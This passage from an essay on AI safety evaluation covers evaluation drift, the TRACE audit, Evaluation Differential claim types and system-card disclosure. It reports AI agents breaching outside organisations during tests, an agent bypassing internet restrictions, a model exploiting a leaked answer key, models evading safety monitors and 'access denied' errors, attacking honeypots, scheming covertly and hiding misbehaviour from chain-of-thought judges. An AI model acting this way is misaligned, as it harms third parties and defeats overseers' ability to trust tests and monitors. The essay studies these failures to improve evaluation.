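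Testing every checkpoint is useful but can miss gradual change if developers compare each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose each update lowers a safety score by 0.1 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. Over 100 updates, the score could fall by 10 points without any of these comparisons detecting a drop. Comparing each checkpoint with the version that originally passed would reveal the decline.

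The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds of this kind, with a new evaluation whenever a model has changed too much since it was last tested. It also suggests logging what models learn, keeping the parts that implement safety separate from those that learn, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update. None of these methods is mature. Drift is hard to measure because a small change in parameters may have a large effect in a context that the test doesn't cover. Frequent testing can also teach a model to pass its evaluations if it learns from them.

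### Tests that reached real organisations

Some mistakes in AI testing caused harm in 2026. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents communicated with one another and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

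At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Training can also affect outside systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

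Although the agents were in a test, the effects on the organisations were no different. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scoring rule can therefore influence what agents do far outside the intended test environment. Evaluation awareness could make such accidents worse, because an agent that recognises a test may wrongly assume that everything it can reach is part of the test.

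The incidents also affected later training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment.

### Separate phases or separate descriptions

Developers could restore these blurred boundaries by training and testing models in secure sandboxes, keeping the parameters fixed during tests and deployment, and keeping test results out of the training data. The breaches are a strong argument for better isolation, and fixed parameters ensure that users get the model that testers examined. But under strict separation, developers would learn less about real users, whom Jackson and colleagues found hardest to simulate, and would take longer to correct failures that appear only in use.

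Another response is to accept that the phases overlap and describe what is happening in each situation. OpenAI points out that companies already monitor models in internal use and build tests from real work, and that they could train future models on records of deployment. When the phases overlap like this, the words "training", "test" and "deployment" leave out important facts, such as whether the parameters change, who could be affected and what is scored.

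| Situation | Do the parameters change? | Who could be affected? | What is scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trial before release | Not during the trial | A small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage |
| Composer in use | Yes, at each new checkpoint | Users and their software | Users' responses |
| Cyber test with working isolation | No | Nobody outside the test | Success at the task |
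| Cyber test with failed isolation | No | Outside organisations | Success at the task |

These responses are compatible because a developer can separate some aspects of the phases without separating others. For example, the developer can run a trial with real users while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The developer can also use the trial to score the model on something that training did not reward, which might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release.

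## What an evaluation report must state

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they concluded. A conclusion such as "the model rarely deceives users" holds only under certain conditions. To judge it, a reader needs to know which conditions the tests covered and how the developer used the results while building the model.

### Four kinds of safety claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues classify safety claims by how well they hold when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. The classification uses the Evaluation Differential (ED), which is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use.

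Some claims are stable, meaning that they hold despite the difference between tests and real use. If a model breaks into a well-protected server once in a test, it can do so, however rarely it would in real use. A claim that a behaviour is no more frequent in real use than in tests is also stable if there is evidence that the tests bring out more of the behaviour.

Claims about how often something happens are usually degraded. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test tasks and ED is negative, the rate in use is above 5%, but the test does not show by how much.

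A claim is inverted if the test appears to support it while real use violates it. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test tasks, and its developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of tasks in use. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, then

*U* = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is two and a half times the limit. In general, a claim that a rate is at most *τ* is inverted if ED < *T* − *τ*, here −5 points. For behaviour that should be common, the inequality is reversed. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in tests and 70% in use, a claim that it refuses at least 90% is inverted.

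Since *U* = *T* − ED, the condition ED < *T* − *τ* is equivalent to *U* > *τ*. Anyone who can measure *U* directly can compare it with the limit *τ* and ignore ED. The number of runs then matters, because a model with a true failure rate of 10% would fail at least 3 of 12 runs about 11% of the time, but at least 25 of 100 runs less than 0.01% of the time.

The formula is more useful when ED has to come from indirect evidence, such as an experiment that makes a model less likely to recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply it to the anti-scheming experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. They conclude only that there is a risk of inversion, because a test that the model doesn't recognise is still not real use, and the published report gives no limit in a form they could check.

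Finally, a claim is undetermined if nobody can estimate ED. This can happen because the auditor lacks access or money, or because the task exists only as a test.

Claims worded differently can fall into different categories on the same data. If the rate is 25%, a claim of "at most 10%" is inverted, but a claim of "at most 30%" is true. A developer could therefore make a failed claim true by relaxing the limit after the evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues require auditors to set the limit beforehand and to print the original claim beside the restricted one.

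### The TRACE audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a procedure for classifying claims, called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). It has five steps:

1. Record the claim word for word, along with the behaviour it concerns, the scoring rule, any limit, the intended use and the version of the model.
2. Put the tasks into two sets of contexts, one test-like and one that resembles real use. Have people sort the contexts without knowing which are which, and list the features that distinguish them.
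3. Gather whatever evidence is available that the model responds to being tested. This can include differences in behaviour, remarks about tests, internal activations and reactions to particular cues.
4. Run the tasks in the deployment-like contexts on the same version of the model and estimate ED with a margin of error. Then remove the suspected cues one at a time to find out which ones affect the result.
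5. Classify the claim and publish the restricted version with the reasons.

If the auditor cannot construct a defensible version of real use in step 2, the claim is undetermined.

An outsider with ordinary access to the model and a budget for many runs can compare behaviour across contexts and remove cues. They can also read remarks in the model's answers, but they can read remarks in its chain of thought only if the developer shows them. Reading activations requires either public weights or the developer's cooperation. For this reason, Vishwarupe and colleagues base the audit on behaviour and treat activations as supporting evidence.

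Step 2 also depends on the developer, because an outsider can invent a plausible user but only the developer has the records that show what most users ask for. If the developer alone defines "real use", however, it can choose a definition that suits its claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the central governance question and want independent auditors to be able to challenge the definition.

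TRACE has been tried only on published accounts of past incidents, without rerunning any tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a question as coming from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found and used the answer key. The claim that the model can do difficult web research remains stable. A claim about how often it would answer users' questions correctly is degraded, because those questions don't come with an answer key. Anthropic reran the affected problems with the leaked answers removed, and the model still answered 8 of 11 correctly. Anthropic then corrected the model's system card. The rerun measures the effect of the leak on those problems, but it is still a benchmark result.

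In about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured whether the model programmed differently when those signs were present, so Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the resulting claim about programming ability as undetermined.

### Operational design domains

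An operational design domain in automated driving is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as certain streets, weather and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any claim about a deployed system. For example, the claim "these cars crash less often than human drivers" is incomplete without a place and time.

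Comparisons between systems can mislead when their domains aren't matched. Companies testing automated cars in California had to report disengagements, occasions when the automated driving was interrupted. Each company chose its own routes, so a low rate could mean a good system or easy roads. Federal crash reports have the same problem, and they also omit the distance driven. A fleet with 10 crashes in a million miles has twice as many crashes as one with 5 crashes in 200,000 miles, but a lower crash rate.

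For a language model, the domain would include the users, their languages, the tasks, the available tools and the amount of human supervision. A developer might claim that a coding agent is safe for employees who work on the company's own code, as long as the agent cannot reach live systems and a person approves each change. Tests under those conditions would not support a claim that the agent is safe to run a customer's servers overnight.

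OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a forecast of the model's behaviour, based on simulating its deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

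An average score depends partly on how common each condition is, as with the translation system at the hospital, so a list of conditions is not enough to predict it. A report should give separate scores for different kinds of task, so that customers can weight the scores by how often they do each kind.

A domain is also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a robotaxi, which its operator can program to stay within certain streets. A chatbot's users can type anything, so its developer has to block requests outside the tested domain or measure how many there are.

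Lin and colleagues include the domain in an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect data to a claim. The contract also specifies what ability the measured events represent, how many opportunities there were for them to occur, how people recorded them, and who had access to the data and chose the comparison. The company that operates a system usually has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result, which creates a conflict of interest. Lin and colleagues would still let operators evaluate their own systems, with open methods and independent replication where possible. They haven't tested whether such contracts improve evaluations.

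### How the developer used each test

TRACE and evaluation contracts help with differences between test and use, but they can miss the effects of selection. Policy G, for example, has an ED of zero because it writes code to fit weak tests in both contexts. TRACE's minimum reporting requirements include the model's version, the contexts and the statistical uncertainty, but not whether the test influenced training.

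A reader who wants to judge selection needs to know how the developer used each test:

| Use of the test | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the data included test items, near-copies or the same type of task |
| Reward | Whether the test's grader, or a similar one, scored outputs during training |
| Choice of checkpoint | How many checkpoints took the test, and how many times |
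| Release decision | The limit, when the developer set it, and how many earlier candidates failed |
| None of these | When the developer built the test, and what the test was held out from |

A report must state how many checkpoints the reported one was chosen from, so that readers can estimate how much of its score is due to luck. Choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints can add three points, so without this number readers can't tell whether a three-point improvement reflects a better model. The report must also state how many candidates failed, because a pass after several failures is weaker evidence when the attempts used similar methods.

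A report that calls a test "held out" also needs to explain what that means. The developer may have kept the test items out of the training data but used the same grader to reward the model, or kept both out of training but used the test results to choose a checkpoint.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes answers to some of these questions for individual tests. OpenAI built two of the alignment tests after Astra finished training. One measures whether a coding agent tries to get around a safety monitor that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other measures whether a model respects obstacles such as "access denied" errors. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

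A third test gives the model very hard hacking puzzles and plants a forbidden target, or honeypot, in the surrounding software. Sol attacked the honeypots in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This disclosure is more informative than calling the test held out, because readers can see what kind of generalisation the test measures. OpenAI clarified these points in a revision six days after it published the card.

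For tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training), OpenAI states that half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. For a set of simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI says the evaluations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so they have influenced development, but it does not explain how.

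The descriptions of the three alignment tests also leave out how many versions of Astra took them and whether a bad result would have delayed the release. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, but its account of that process does not name the tests or the required scores. A test built after training cannot influence the training updates, but its results could still influence the release.

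Comparisons with an older model can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Another test tempts an agent to follow improper instructions on a message board. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to draw out the behaviour, but does not say in its description which model it used for the revisions. If it used Sol, part of the difference between Sol's 52% and Astra's 0% comes from how OpenAI chose the final version of the test.

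The 53% fall in flags on internal coding tasks is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra may misbehave less, or it may reveal less of its misbehaviour to the judge. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results together with the limits of monitoring, but does not estimate how much of the fall those limits could explain.

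Readers also need to know how many runs produced a result of zero failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.3%. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on two planted targets is weak evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI published its next major card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, in November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an online commentary that quotes the card, the new Astra did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Under TRACE, equal scores would then support a weaker claim about the newer model, unless someone showed that the extra awareness did not affect its behaviour.

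In the executive summary of its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that apply when customers use it. It also used a variant with reduced safety training to measure the ability to run covert influence campaigns. Neither set-up matches deployment, but both are reasonable ways to look for an upper limit on risk. The summary compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests, but it doesn't state whether those tests influenced training or the choice of checkpoint. Summaries normally leave such details to the body of the card, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic withholds them.

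Anthropic has disclosed this kind of information before. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it acknowledged that some honeypot tests closely resembled training tasks. It also added a paragraph to the card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Without such training, the model was not directly rewarded for hiding its reasoning, which makes the reasoning better evidence.

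Reports are weaker at stating limits. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a card that Anthropic published in November, agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that readers cannot tell how high a score on biological risks would have had to be to trigger the next level of precautions. Without a limit set in advance, readers can judge whether the decision seems sensible, but not whether any score could have changed it.

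Differences in how laboratories evaluate their systems make results even harder to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories often test different things and, even when they report the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Whether disclosure spoils a test

A detailed public report could make the next audit less reliable, because a developer that knows which cues an audit will check can train its model to ignore those cues while still responding to others. The developer can also train the model to stop remarking on tests, or train away the internal features that auditors look for.

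Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They propose publishing the method but keeping some test contexts and cues secret, replacing them regularly, and using several versions of real use so that a model can't be tuned to just one. They expect that auditors will have to keep changing their methods, and they don't claim that these measures solve the problem.

The objection applies much less to information about selection. A developer can state that it ran a test on 12 checkpoints and that the reward didn't use the test's grader, without revealing a single item. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on a test it wrote, since it already has the items. Publishing test items does carry a risk, because later models may learn from the published text what such tests look like. Developers can reduce this risk by showing the items to an outside auditor and publishing them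 only after retiring the test.

### Measuring a test's own errors

Even a complete account of how a developer used a test doesn't show how often the test is wrong. Suppose a model passes 97% of a safety test. If the test catches a share *s* of bad answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, the true share of bad answers is

(0.03 − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If a test flags 3% of answers as bad, the true share of bad answers depends on the test's error rates. With no false alarms, the true share is about 3% if the test catches 99% of bad answers and 5% if it catches 60%. If the test catches 60% but also wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the true share is 1.7%.

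Experimenters can estimate these error rates by training models with known faults and checking whether the test finds them. They can also vary the strength of a fault. Suppose a test has 50 items and catches 60% of bad answers. If a model gives bad answers 5% of the time, the test has a 78% chance of catching at least one. If the model gives them 1% of the time, the chance falls to 26%. Readers could use a series of such results to see the smallest fault that the test is likely to find.

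A planted fault may not resemble one that arises by accident. It may be cruder and so easier to find, or the model may be less likely to hide it. Training large models with deliberate faults is also expensive, and a capable model might still detect that it is being tested.

Planted faults can still show what a test misses. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' standard questions revealed almost none of the misalignment that appeared when the same questions came with a request for a Python string. Catching a planted fault is weaker evidence, because the test might not catch a different one. Developers should therefore report error rates separately for each kind of fault.

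Developers can also use faults that arose naturally. If OpenAI kept the version of GPT-4o it withdrew in April 2025, for example, it could run a new sycophancy test on that version and see whether the result would have stopped the release. This needs no extra training, but it covers only failures that somebody has already noticed.

GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a check of this kind in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Sol attacked the honeypots in more than half of its runs, so Astra's zero isn't simply due to a test that can't detect such attacks. But if Astra is better than Sol at recognising honeypots, the test could detect the tendency to attack in Sol and miss it in Astra. OpenAI could check this by training a copy of Astra to attack only when it sees no sign of a test. That would give a more relevant error rate, but would require deliberately building a dangerous model.
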